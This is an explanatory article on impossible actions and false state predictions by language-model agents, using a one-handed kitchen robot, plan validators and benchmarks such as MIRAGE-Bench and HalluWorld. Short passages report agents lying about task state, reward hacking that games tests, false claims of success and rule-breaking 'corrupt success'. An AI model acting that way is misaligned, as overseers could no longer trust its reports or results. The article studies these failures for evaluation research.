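# Impossible actions and false state predictions by language-model agents

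## What makes an agent's action physically or causally impossible?

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. In a language-model agent, such a model repeatedly receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. The environment may be a kitchen, a simulated house, a web page or a folder of program code. Agents make some errors that rarely arise in ordinary question answering. An agent might reach for an object when its hand is already full, try to open a file that nobody created, or report that a cup is on the table after a command that could not have put it there. In some cases the action is impossible in the circumstances, while in others it is possible but could not cause the result the agent predicts. Researchers often call both kinds of error hallucination, a word with several competing definitions.

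*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes how an agent runs. Perception turns a raw observation into input for the model, memory carries information from step to step, and reasoning produces an action. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, and a monitoring component compares the outcome with the prediction. The state is the set of facts that hold in the environment at a given moment. The agent has only its own record of those facts, and *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls this record the agent's belief state.

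### A one-handed robot and an egg

Take a kitchen robot with one hand. It stands at the fridge, with a counter in reach, holding a bowl. Someone tells it to take an egg from the fridge, which is closed. Four facts describe the starting state:

s₀ = {hand = bowl, fridge = closed, bowl's place = hand, egg's place = fridge}

Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state.

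| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| put down bowl | hand = bowl | hand ← empty; bowl's place ← counter |
| open fridge | hand = empty; fridge = closed | fridge ← open |
| take egg | hand = empty; fridge = open; egg's place = fridge | hand ← egg; egg's place ← hand |

The robot cannot take the egg in s₀, because its hand is full and the fridge is shut. It cannot open the fridge either. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides on automated planning, expresses this with a transition function γ, the rule that gives the next state for a state and an action. The function is partial: for some pairs it has no value, and an action is possible in a state exactly when γ has a value there. The next state then combines the action's effects with every old fact that those effects leave alone. For the kitchen:

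- γ(s₀, take egg) is undefined.
- γ(s₀, put down bowl) = s₁ = {hand = empty, fridge = closed, bowl's place = counter, egg's place = fridge}
- γ(s₁, open fridge) = s₂ = {hand = empty, fridge = open, bowl's place = counter, egg's place = fridge}
- γ(s₂, take egg) = s₃ = {hand = egg, fridge = open, bowl's place = counter, egg's place = hand}

The three actions in this order make an executable plan, meaning that each action is possible in the state where the robot would perform it. An executable plan does not have to reach its goal. For example, putting down the bowl and then stopping is also an executable plan.

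An action is physically impossible in a state when γ is undefined there, and a predicted result is causally impossible when it includes a change that γ does not produce. Both depend on the rules someone has chosen. A person with a bowl in one hand might open the fridge door with an elbow, but the table describes a robot that can't. Whoever writes the table also decides whether opening an open fridge is impossible or merely pointless. Planning researchers usually write such tables in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from about 1996.

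### Where the physics goes

The table has no rule that an egg can be in only one place at a time. This holds because "egg's place" is a variable with a single value, so a new value replaces the old one. Nau also presents an older notation, in which a state is a list of true statements. There, taking the egg must add "egg in hand" and delete "egg in fridge", and an author who forgets the deletion leaves the egg in two places. One PDDL listing in the slides contains a similar mistake, giving the action for picking up a container the effects of driving the robot somewhere else. The notation also permits absurd states, such as an egg in an empty hand, but correct action rules applied to a correct starting state never lead to one.

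γ captures the order of cause and effect because it depends only on the present state and the action chosen in it. No action can depend on a fact that only a later action will bring about. "Take egg, open fridge, put down bowl" has the same three actions as the executable plan, but in a different order, and it fails at the first action.

Things also stay as they are until something changes them. The textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* calls this the STRIPS assumption, after an early planner that worked with the robot Shakey. Anything an action's effects don't mention keeps its value, so there is no need to list everything the action leaves unchanged. But the assumption can also exclude real possibilities. In the chapter's example, a delivery robot keeps its coffee until it delivers it, which implies that the robot can't drop the coffee and nobody can steal it.

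### Five errors

A precondition violation is an attempt to carry out an action whose preconditions do not hold, such as "take egg" in s₀. Usually an earlier action could have made them hold. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a test of household planning, gives the example of fetching an object without first opening the box that contains it, and classifies this as a missing step. It has a separate class for affordance errors, where an affordance is what an object allows an agent to do with it. Trying to open an egg as if it had a hinged lid is an affordance error, because no earlier action could make it possible.

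An action can also be impossible because its object does not exist. If the kitchen has no whisk, the set of actions does not include "take whisk" at all, so the robot cannot make the action possible by meeting a condition such as having an empty hand.

The next error is a false prediction. The robot opens the fridge, and the agent records that the robot is now holding the egg. Opening the fridge was possible and succeeded, but it didn't put the egg in the robot's hand. The error causes no problem until the agent tries to crack the egg, which the robot isn't holding.

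An agent can also miss a side effect, a change that the action makes but the agent doesn't predict. Suppose the egg is now in the bowl and the robot carries the bowl to the stove, which moves the egg too. If the agent's record still has the egg on the counter, its next attempt to pick it up there will violate a precondition. Side effects are awkward to specify even when people write the rules by hand, because many depend on circumstances. For example, moving the bowl moves the egg only if the egg is in the bowl. Standard STRIPS rules cannot state a conditional effect directly, as *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* explains, so the person writing them has to split one action into several.

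Some errors are latent failures, which block no action when the agent makes them but spoil the result later. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a test of cooking plans, borrows the term from safety engineering. In its main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board and then uses the unwashed board for salad vegetables. Each step satisfies its preconditions, but the vegetables are contaminated. The paper classes such failures as irreversible because no later step can undo them, whereas a cook who forgets to salt a soup can still add the salt.

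A latent failure can be detected only if the state includes the relevant facts. None of the four facts in s₀ is about temperature, so an open fridge does no harm under those rules. To catch the contaminated salad, which an ordinary precondition check would have passed, Lu and colleagues had to give surfaces a "contaminated" property, let it spread on contact, and inspect the final state for contaminated food that had been served.

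### The same structure in software

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) traces the practice of writing preconditions for programs to Hoare's 1969 work, which describes a program F by a triple {P} F {Q}. If the precondition P holds for the input, Q must hold for the input and output together. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, P is that the list is not empty. *ToolGate* (2026) applies the same form to an agent's tools. Its file-listing tool has the precondition that the current folder exists in the file system and the postcondition that the result matches the folder's contents. A successful call stores the listing in a record of the state.

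Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, do this for agents that write code. For a proposed action a in state s, they collect the facts that a takes for granted, φ(a), and check each against the actual workspace. The facts that turn out false form a set H(a, s), and an empty set means that the check has found no obstacle. One of their examples is an agent that imports `env` from a module that exports only `Env`. All five errors have counterparts here:

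| Error | With files | With a database |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition violation | Writing to a file that the account may only read | Withdrawing more than a balance rule allows |
| Object that does not exist | Importing `env` when the module has only `Env` | Querying a column that the table lacks |
| Predicted effect the action cannot cause | Recording a file as saved after a command that only displayed it | Recording a price as changed after a query that only read it |
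| Missed side effect | Renaming a folder but keeping the old paths of its files | Deleting a customer and overlooking that the orders went too |
| Latent failure | Saving results in a temporary folder that the system later clears | Storing dates with day and month swapped |

An agent's state is easier to check in software than in a kitchen. A program can look up exactly whether a file exists, with almost no computation, whereas a robot has to infer from a camera image whether the fridge is shut.

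### Two definitions of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination against a reference world, an explicit specification of what is true, such as a source document, a database or the state of a simulator. The definition also includes a view, the part of that world the model can see, and a conflict policy for sources that disagree. A truth function then marks each claim in the model's output as true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the paper's web example, an agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent issues a click on a submit button, which falsely implies that the page has one.

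*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents at frozen decision points, defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the agent's task instructions, interaction history or current observations. Hallucinated actions are thus a subset of wrong actions. The paper classifies a robot's attempt to move without first standing up as bad planning rather than hallucination.

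Shan and colleagues count any tool call that violates a precondition as a hallucination, so reaching for the egg with a full hand is one. Zhang and colleagues would call it bad planning, unless the agent misread or disregarded what it was told about the bowl. Liu and colleagues also treat planning errors separately, but their test depends on how an evaluator turns an action into claims. They let whoever designs the evaluation decide whether "take egg" implies the claim "my hand is empty".

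An out-of-date log shows the difference between the two definitions more clearly. Suppose a log in an agent's context gives the path of a configuration file it needs, but a colleague has since moved the file, and the agent can't tell from anything it sees. The agent tries to open the file at the old path and gets an error. If the reference world is the live file system, the agent has hallucinated, because its action implies that the file is still there. By the faithfulness definition it hasn't, because it used its information correctly. If the agent instead ignores the log and invents a path that happens to be the file's new location, it has hallucinated by the faithfulness definition but not when judged against the live file system.

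With small changes to the case, the two definitions agree. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on the reference-world definition, describes a stale log that contradicts what the agent can currently observe. An agent that follows this log disregards an observation, so it hallucinates under either definition, provided the conflict policy ranks the live view above the log. An evaluator could also choose the log itself as the reference world, much as a summary is judged only against its source document, and then even the first agent does not hallucinate. The reference-world definition therefore can't be applied until someone specifies the reference world.

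The definitions seem to me-too often to compete for a single job when they do two.

They answer two different questions: whether the agent's picture of the world is false, and whether the agent mishandled its information. Only the first matters for predicting whether the action will fail, since the file is missing either way. The second matters for choosing a fix, because better reasoning can't help an agent whose only source is stale, but a fresh directory listing can. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) merges the questions by counting as a hallucination any step that is inconsistent with the evidence, background knowledge or the agent's assigned role, so even a true statement counts if the wrong agent makes it. From here on, hallucination means a statement or action that presupposes something false about the environment. By this definition, the agent with the stale log hallucinates even though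 its reasoning is not at fault.

### Errors that look similar

A poor action can still be possible. If the robot carries the bowl to a table across the room before coming back for the egg, it wastes time, but γ is defined at every step and the predictions may all be right.

In a motor slip, the agent chooses a sound action but the hardware fails to carry it out, as in Nau's example of a gripper that slips on a doorknob. Lin and colleagues allow for such failures by assigning probabilities to several possible next states instead of predicting just one. In their example, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. If the command fails, an agent that predicted darkness still predicted a possible outcome. But if it doesn't check and carries on as if the lights were off, its record of the state is wrong.

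Deception is harder to separate from hallucination. If an agent's record shows the egg still in the fridge but the agent tells the user that the egg is in the bowl, its statement is false even though its picture of the world is correct. Liu and colleagues reserve the term hallucination for a mistaken picture of the world, but their formal test examines only the output, so it would count this lie as a hallucination. The error labels in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents in business software, distinguish invented facts about the state, false claims of success, claims of actions that are absent from the record, and forgetting. These labels also describe only the transcript, which is often not enough to tell whether a false report was a mistake or a lie.

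Reward hacking, the exploitation of a flaw in how a task is scored, is another related problem. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of a data store that keeps only a seed and regenerates the values it was supposed to store, because the tests reward that shortcut. An agent that calls a nonexistent compression function, by contrast, is hallucinating and gains nothing from the call.

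### Place in the survey taxonomy

Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by the stage where they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication between agents. Steps in the wrong order fall under reasoning. Invented tools or parameters and claims of work the agent never did fall under execution, and reliance on outdated memory falls under memorization. Missed side effects and latent failures have no category of their own, though many would count as reasoning errors about how steps depend on each other.

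The same error can originate at different stages, because the five errors are defined by how an action or prediction relates to the state, whatever produced it. The robot may reach for the egg with a full hand because its camera missed the bowl, its memory failed to retain it, its plan didn't account for it, or another robot reported that the hand was free. The transition function is undefined in all four cases, but each needs a different fix.

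## How are these errors detected and counted?

To detect these errors, an evaluator has to compare the agent's actions or predictions with a standard for what is correct. A program can do the whole comparison in a small formal world, where every rule is written down. Live websites and office chat systems have no complete set of written rules, so evaluators there often rely on people or a second language model to read a record of the run and judge it.

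### Replaying a plan in a validator

The usual validator for PDDL plans is VAL, a program that grew out of an international planning competition with several thousand plans to check (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004). It takes the action rules, the starting state, the goal and the plan. VAL first checks whether the first action's preconditions hold in the starting state. If they do, it applies the action's effects to get the next state, then checks the next action against that state. If any precondition fails, the plan fails. A plan is valid if every action can be executed and the final state meets the goal.

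*SCOPE* (2026), a planning system built around a validator of this kind, also uses it to check that every object in the plan exists and has the right type. When a plan fails, the validator returns the number of the failing action, the missing facts and any unmet goals.

To try this on the kitchen robot, add two actions to its rules:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| put egg in bowl | hand = egg; bowl's place = counter | hand ← empty; egg's place ← bowl |
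| close fridge | hand = empty; fridge = open | fridge ← closed |

The goal is to have the egg in the bowl, and an agent proposes five steps:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | hand | fridge | bowl's place | egg's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | (start) | – | bowl | closed | hand | fridge |
| 1 | put down bowl | hold | empty | closed | counter | fridge |
| 2 | open fridge | hold | empty | open | counter | fridge |
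| 3 | take egg | hold | egg | open | counter | hand |
| 4 | close fridge | **fail: hand = egg** | egg | open | counter | hand |
| 5 | put egg in bowl | hold, if the replay continues | empty | open | counter | bowl |

Step 4 is impossible because the robot's only hand still holds the egg. The plan is therefore not executable, and by default the replay ends there. VAL can also give repair advice, which here would be to make "hand = empty" true before step 4. Howey and colleagues explain that the advice identifies the missing condition but not an action that would bring it about. Swapping the last two steps would fix this plan.

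### A correct result with an impossible step

Suppose the robot works in a simulator that returns an error message at step 4 and lets the robot continue. Step 5 succeeds and the egg ends up in the bowl. A score based only on the final result counts this as a success, the same as if the steps had been in the right order.

Agents often reach correct results while breaking rules, although most of the evidence concerns rules of procedure. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921. Some of the 254 lacked a necessary permission, and 126 contained an action or message that no evidence supported. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases (81.6%) but broke a rule in 36% of those it completed, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls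 completing a task while breaking rules "corrupt success" and found it in about 27% of GPT-5's successes on customer-service tasks.

These figures measure rule violations rather than impossible actions, since an agent is able to send a message without permission. Some of the violations are also minor. In one example from *Willful Disobedience* (2026), the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which broke the protocol but would not necessarily affect the outcome. Still, the figures show how much a check of the final state can miss. Such a check would also miss an impossible step that returns a harmless error.

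Final scores can also mislead because of flaws in the benchmark itself. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers covering 19 agent benchmarks and sorted the failures into six groups: tool calls, planning under constraints, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and the validity of the measurements. In the last group, they cite a re-analysis of SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. After leaked solutions were removed and weak tests accounted for, one agent's success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4%. Corrections can also raise scores, as when evaluators drop web tasks that no longer work, so a benchmark score can change without any change in the agents.

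Albayaydh and colleagues find real progress in single tool calls, short web tasks and well-specified coding. They find less when an agent must satisfy many constraints at once or keep track of a state over a long run. In their most extreme example, GPT-4 completed 0.6% of travel plans correctly but met individual constraints far more often. They therefore recommend reporting success rates for both individual constraints and whole plans. Their review is narrative rather than systematic, relies heavily on models that have since been replaced and leaves out purely robotic benchmarks, so it offers little evidence of how often agents attempt physically impossible actions.

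### Counting violations

Two simple measures come straight from a replay:

- share of executable plans = plans without a violation ÷ all plans
- violations per plan = total violations ÷ all plans

Take four plans for the egg. In this count, an impossible action leaves the state unchanged and the replay continues.

| Plan | Executable? | Egg in bowl at the end? | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order: put down bowl, open fridge, take egg, put egg in bowl, close fridge | yes | yes | 0 |
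| Fridge closed too early: the same, with the last two steps swapped | no | yes | 1 |
| Bowl never put down: the right order without its first step | no | no | 4 |
| Gives up: put down bowl, then stop | yes | no | 0 |

Two of the four plans (50%) are executable, and there are 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 violations per plan. Scoring by the final result also gives 50%, but the plan that closes the fridge too early passes and the one that gives up fails. Only one of the four plans (25%) is valid, the one in the right order.

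Real results can show a similar gap. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older small model, wrote executable plans for 45% of solvable tasks when asked directly, but valid plans for only 25%. An evaluator who reports only the first figure gives credit for plans that can be executed but don't reach the goal.

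Longer plans have more chances to go wrong, so violations per action is a fairer measure when plans differ in length. The four plans contain 15 actions in total, so there is one violation for every three actions.

### Comparing the agent's state with the true one

A replay tests actions, and an agent can choose a possible action while expecting the wrong result. To catch this, an evaluator has the agent write down the facts it expects after each action, carries out the action in a simulator and compares the two lists. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, use this comparison to test a planner that combines a language model with a small learned world model. They call the resulting measure the hallucinated-state rate:

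hallucinated-state rate = predicted facts that disagree with the true state ÷ all predicted facts

Suppose the agent that closes the fridge too early expects every step to work and ignores the error message. Its predictions for the first three steps are right. After steps 4 and 5, it predicts that the fridge is closed, but the fridge is open both times. The agent predicts four facts for each of five steps, so 2 of its 20 predictions are wrong, a rate of 10%.

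The hallucinated-state rate depends on what the evaluator lets the agent see and which facts count. If the agent receives the true state before each step, as in Song and Cai's setup, it no longer carries the mistake into step 5, and the rate falls to 1 in 20, or 5%. Most facts stay the same from one step to the next, so many correct predictions are easy. In a house with hundreds of objects, an agent that always predicted "nothing changes" would have a rate close to zero. If only predicted changes count, the original agent got one of eight wrong, or 12.5%.

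Even a low error rate per step can make an error likely over a long run. If the chance of an error is p at every step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in H steps is 1 − (1 − p)^H. At 2% per step, the chance is about 64% over 50 steps. Song and Cai offer the formula only as a reference point, because one wrong prediction often leads to another.

### Asking questions during a run

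Few agents write out a full state unprompted. An evaluator can instead stop at a chosen moment and ask about one fact. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, add a yes-or-no question such as "Is the key currently in the box?" to the agent's history h. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a score to each candidate, and the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" shows which way the model leans and how strongly. Some questions attract a "yes" whatever has happened, so the researchers ask the same question with an empty history and subtract the result:

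β = [score(yes) − score(no)] with history h − [score(yes) − score(no)] with no history

They multiply β by +1 if the true answer is yes and by −1 if it is no. A positive product means the agent leans towards the truth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question after the failed step 4 is "Is the fridge closed?" and "yes" leads "no" by 2.5 points. With an empty history, "yes" leads by 0.5, so β is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. The fridge is open, so the correct answer is "no" and the final value is −2.0, which means the agent leans clearly towards the wrong answer.

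Wang and colleagues ask the agent about the current state at three moments: before an action, after the action but before its result appears, and after the result appears. An answer that becomes wrong at the second moment points to a bad prediction. If it is still wrong at the third, the agent has also failed to take in the result. A final score can't distinguish an agent that only predicted badly from one that also failed to take in the result.

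Asking the agent a question can change the run, because a question about the fridge may prompt it to look there. It is safer to ask in a copy of the history and then discard the copy. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) asks its questions in separate passes through the model. It also trains small classifiers on the model's internal activity to detect the agent's position, whether it holds a key and whether a door is open. This removes the need for questions but requires access to the model's internals, and a classifier may detect a fact that the agent does not use when it chooses an action.

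### Freezing a decision: MIRAGE-Bench

Web pages and office software rarely come with a complete set of formal rules. They also make errors hard to reproduce, since an agent may reach a risky moment in one run and never come near it in the next. Zhang and colleagues designed MIRAGE-Bench around both difficulties. They searched existing agent benchmarks for situations that regularly lead to hallucinated actions and chose six:

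- questions that fall outside the agent's task
- actions that do not have the expected effect
- goals that the environment cannot satisfy
- unclear or misleading instructions
- histories that already contain repeated or failed actions
- distracting pop-ups

They then ran agents on tasks likely to produce these situations and discarded by hand the runs that failed for unrelated reasons. In the remaining runs, they looked for a step where the risk was present and the agent had enough information to respond correctly. They saved the model's entire input at that step (its instructions, history and latest observation), so that any other model can receive the same input and choose one next action. To produce more cases, they had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite only the observation.

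In one snapshot, an agent has to write to two colleagues about their passwords. It has written to Mike Chen and tried to switch to Mark Johnson's chat, but the click failed and the page still shows Mike's chat. A model that reads the page will try again, but one that falsely predicts that the click succeeded will leak Mark's password to Mike.

A judge, also o4-mini, reads the model's reasoning and its chosen action. It gives 2 points for a faithful action, 0 for a hallucinated one and 1 for something in between, such as continuing to search for a button that isn't there. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that score 0. These are some of the results, for models from 2024 and the first half of 2025:

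| Model | All situations | Action lacked its expected effect | Pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.0% | 20.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.8% | 26.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.4% | 46.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 33.9% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2% | 56.4% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately collected moments at which agents go wrong, so these rates do not mean that agents hallucinated in a third of their ordinary steps. The snapshots are better suited to comparing models under identical conditions. Each snapshot also ends after one action, so a model has no chance to discover its mistake on the next page.

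The comparison also depends on the judge. On 160 samples that people had also scored, o4-mini matched the human score 75.6% of the time. It recognised 78.9% of the hallucinated actions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89.5%. When o4-mini was run again with some randomness in its output, it repeated its earlier scores only 82% to 85% of the time. The five-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks small compared with these disagreements, unless the judge's errors affect both models equally.

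### How far to trust a model judge

A judge can recognise most faulty runs simply by being suspicious of every run. To expose this, Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-service desk where the correct procedure is known exactly. A script first handles each case correctly. A program then inserts a single fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, so that every faulty run has a correct twin. The useful measure is the difference between the two:

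paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct twins flagged

One judge, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, received only the customer's request and the final reply. For four of the six kinds of fault, the reply was identical in the faulty run and its correct twin. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the correct twins just as often, so its paired discrimination was zero.

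Given the full record and told to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. With the same record and instructions, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged every correct run. The better judge still missed most invented promises in the reply itself. The faults in Mohammadi's study are artificial and both models date from 2024, so the exact rates may not carry over to current judges. The zero result without the full record would carry over, because no judge can tell two runs apart from identical text.

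Newer judges can agree closely with people. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra matched human labels in 92.2% of 245 runs on whether an agent had recognised an error it inherited. Its kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.773. Accuracy still depends on the type of question. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, the judge made no errors about taps and swipes, the kind of fact a program could often have checked instead. It erred on 13% to 16% of questions such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly.

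*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so an evaluator cannot in general measure them on one agent and assume they hold for another. It recommends having people check a random sample of runs, and reporting a range instead of a single score for any agent on which they have not validated the judge.

### Choices that change the score

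The plan that closes the fridge too early fails if an impossible action ends the run and succeeds if it only returns an error. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues end the run because such an action could be dangerous in a real system. Trying to take the egg with a full hand therefore ends the run, but a call that names an unknown object, such as a whisk that doesn't exist, only returns an error and uses up one of the agent's allowed calls. They acknowledge that a test which only reported violations would be more lenient towards agents that act step by step. An agent can also learn from an error message, much as a person may try a door to find out whether it is locked, but a raw count of violations penalises the agent for doing so.

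Some environments execute invalid actions. Mohammadi's customer-service environment pays a refund even if nobody has checked eligibility, as a real payment system might, and only a separate checker records the error.

The number of violations counted in a plan depends on what the validator does after the first error. The robot that never puts down its bowl makes one mistake, but the count can be one, three or four. If the replay stops at the first violation, the count is one. If the replay continues and leaves the state unchanged after each failure, all four actions fail. If the validator applies the effects of impossible actions anyway, the fridge opens and the last action succeeds, so the count is three. This third method also puts the egg in the bowl and leaves the bowl in a hand that is also empty, a state the rules could never have produced. The validator VAL has an option to continue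 after a failed precondition, though the plan still counts as failed (King's College London, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*). The share of executable plans is the same under all three methods, which makes it easier to compare across studies than violations per plan.

The meaning of a violation depends on whether the agent was told the rules. An agent that has never been told the robot has only one hand may reasonably plan to open the fridge while holding a bowl, so its violation shows that it lacked information. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues hide the PDDL but describe every action's requirements and effects in ordinary prose, and they warn agents that act step by step that an impossible action will end the run. A violation in their test therefore means that the agent failed to apply a rule it had been given or lost track of the state.

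A validator can only check a plan against the rules it has. It will pass a faulty plan if the rules omit that closing the fridge needs a free hand, and reject a sound plan if they include a condition that the real kitchen doesn't have. Translating the rules into prose can also introduce errors. GPT-5 wrote the prose descriptions for Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, who checked them by hand but could not rule out remaining mistakes. An agent that followed a mistaken description would lose marks for it. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) checks plans against reference rules fixed in advance. *SCOPE* revises its formal rules as it goes, so a pass shows only that the plan agrees with the current version. It also runs the plan in a simulator to check whether those rules match the environment.

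## Can a language model predict what an action will change?

An agent that knew the current state and could predict γ exactly would never plan an impossible step by mistake. No language model can do this in every environment, and error rates vary widely between environments. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, gets about one in a hundred questions wrong when asked what a chess move would change, but one in four when asked about gates and rising water in a small invented world.

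### A tap fills a cup

Early measurements came from text games, small simulated worlds in which a player types commands. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) recorded 76,369 transitions from 31 games about everyday science, such as adjusting the temperature of a bath or mixing paint. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. They tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on 2,954 of these transitions. The model received the action, a list of every object and its properties, and, in most versions of the test, the rules of the game. It then had to write out the next state.

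The study splits each transition in two. When a player turns on a tap above a cup, the action itself only switches the tap on. The water then fills the cup without any further action. In the notation of the kitchen example, γ(s, a) = F_env(F_act(s, a)), where F_act makes the action's direct change and F_env adds whatever the environment does by itself. These are GPT-4's best scores across the different versions of the test:

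| What GPT-4 had to predict | When something changed | When nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| The action's direct effect | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| Changes the environment makes by itself | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| The full transition | 59.9% | 73.9% |

GPT-4 did better on the full transition than on the environment's part of it because a full transition counts as a change if either the action or the environment changes something. For example, taking an apple moves the apple, and the environment often changes nothing else.

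GPT-4 depended heavily on the written rules, and without them it predicted at most 24.4% of the environment's changes. It handled simple on-off properties well and made more of its errors on properties that need arithmetic, such as temperature. When it had to predict the action's direct effects and the environment's changes together, it often failed to update properties that it got right when predicting the environment's changes alone.

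Four of the researchers tried the task on examples from five games and got 80% right, while GPT-4 got 49%. People can clearly do better than GPT-4 on these games, but the size of the gap means little, because the researchers had picked the games on which GPT-4 did worst and chosen examples so that it would be right about half the time.

### Objects the action doesn't name

Later models still struggle when the effects of an action spread. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 predictions about program code, office software, games, science and dialogue. Each model reads a record of earlier actions and their results, then predicts the result of one more action, which the researchers execute to get the correct answer. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored highest with 49.6%, while Grok 4.6 scored 28.1%.

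On average, the models were right 43.5% of the time when the action changed nothing and about 27% of the time when it changed only the objects it named. When the action also changed an object it didn't name, as the tap does with the cup, the average fell to 5.1%. GPT-6 Astra reached 34.3% in these cases.

The 5.1% figure makes side effects look harder to predict than they are. Of the 977 items with changes to unnamed objects, 945 are artificial audits with very long histories, and a single wrong value makes the whole answer count as wrong. The models were right about 40% of the time on the 14 items that combine a change to an unnamed object with a short history. This sample is small, but it suggests that the length of the audits causes much of the drop.

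In one of the audits, a model got such an answer wrong by applying the rules correctly to the wrong state. Whether the system allows a request depends on votes, and a hidden number determines their weights. The record sets or changes that number 49 times over 720 turns but never prints it. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and then applied every rule correctly to that value.

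A model can also predict success for an impossible action. In one game, the player had already reached the limit on how many items they could craft. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next item would be made, but the game did not allow it. The prediction would have been reasonable based on the last action alone.

The GlobeBench ranking is weak evidence of how capable Anthropic's models are, because Saban and colleagues count refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 items, nearly all because of safeguards against cyberattacks. Its overall score was 26.4%, but it was right on about 45% of the items it answered.

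### HalluWorld's three environments

GlobeBench mixes many causes of error in one answer. HalluWorld, Liu and colleagues' benchmark built on the reference-world definition, instead tests separate abilities with separate questions, in three environments. The gridworlds are rooms drawn on a square grid, with keys, doors, fire, floods and pressure plates, and they have 33 levels and 839 questions. The chess part has seven kinds of question, each asked about 50 or so positions. For the terminal part, the researchers recorded GPT-4o-mini working on 110 software tasks through typed commands, then asked other models 529 questions about the recordings.

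The questions fall into five types:

- perceptual: reading off something in view, such as the colour of a ball
- memory: keeping track of earlier events, such as how many black pieces white has captured
- causal: working out a consequence, such as which tiles a flood will cover or whether a move would leave a king in check
- uncertainty: recognising that the evidence doesn't settle the answer
- compound: combining several sources or rooms

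In the terminal, a causal question might concern a command that nobody ran. One recording shows a program crashing because it uses a setting called `alpha`. The question is what would have happened if the agent had renamed it `lora_alpha`. (The program would probably have run.)

The models range from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, from 2026. Newer versions have since replaced the leading ones. GPT-5.5 did best overall in all three environments, with these error rates:

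| Question type | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Memory | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Causal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |
| Compound | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

### Is there a general causal deficit?

GPT-5.5 got only one of about a hundred causal questions wrong in chess (1.0%) and one in the terminal (0.9%). Its gridworld results, which suggest that it can read a scene but can't work out what happens next, therefore don't hold across environments. The terminal result needs some caution because GPT-5.4 wrote those questions, and they may favour its successor. The chess result doesn't have this problem because a chess program computes the answers.

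Other models have a different pattern. All of these used extended reasoning, meaning that they wrote out intermediate steps before answering:

| Causal errors | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.0% | 44.0% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.2% | 48.0% | 10.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 matches GPT-5.5 in the gridworlds but gets nearly half the chess questions wrong. If models differed only in the strength of a single causal ability, we would not see both results.

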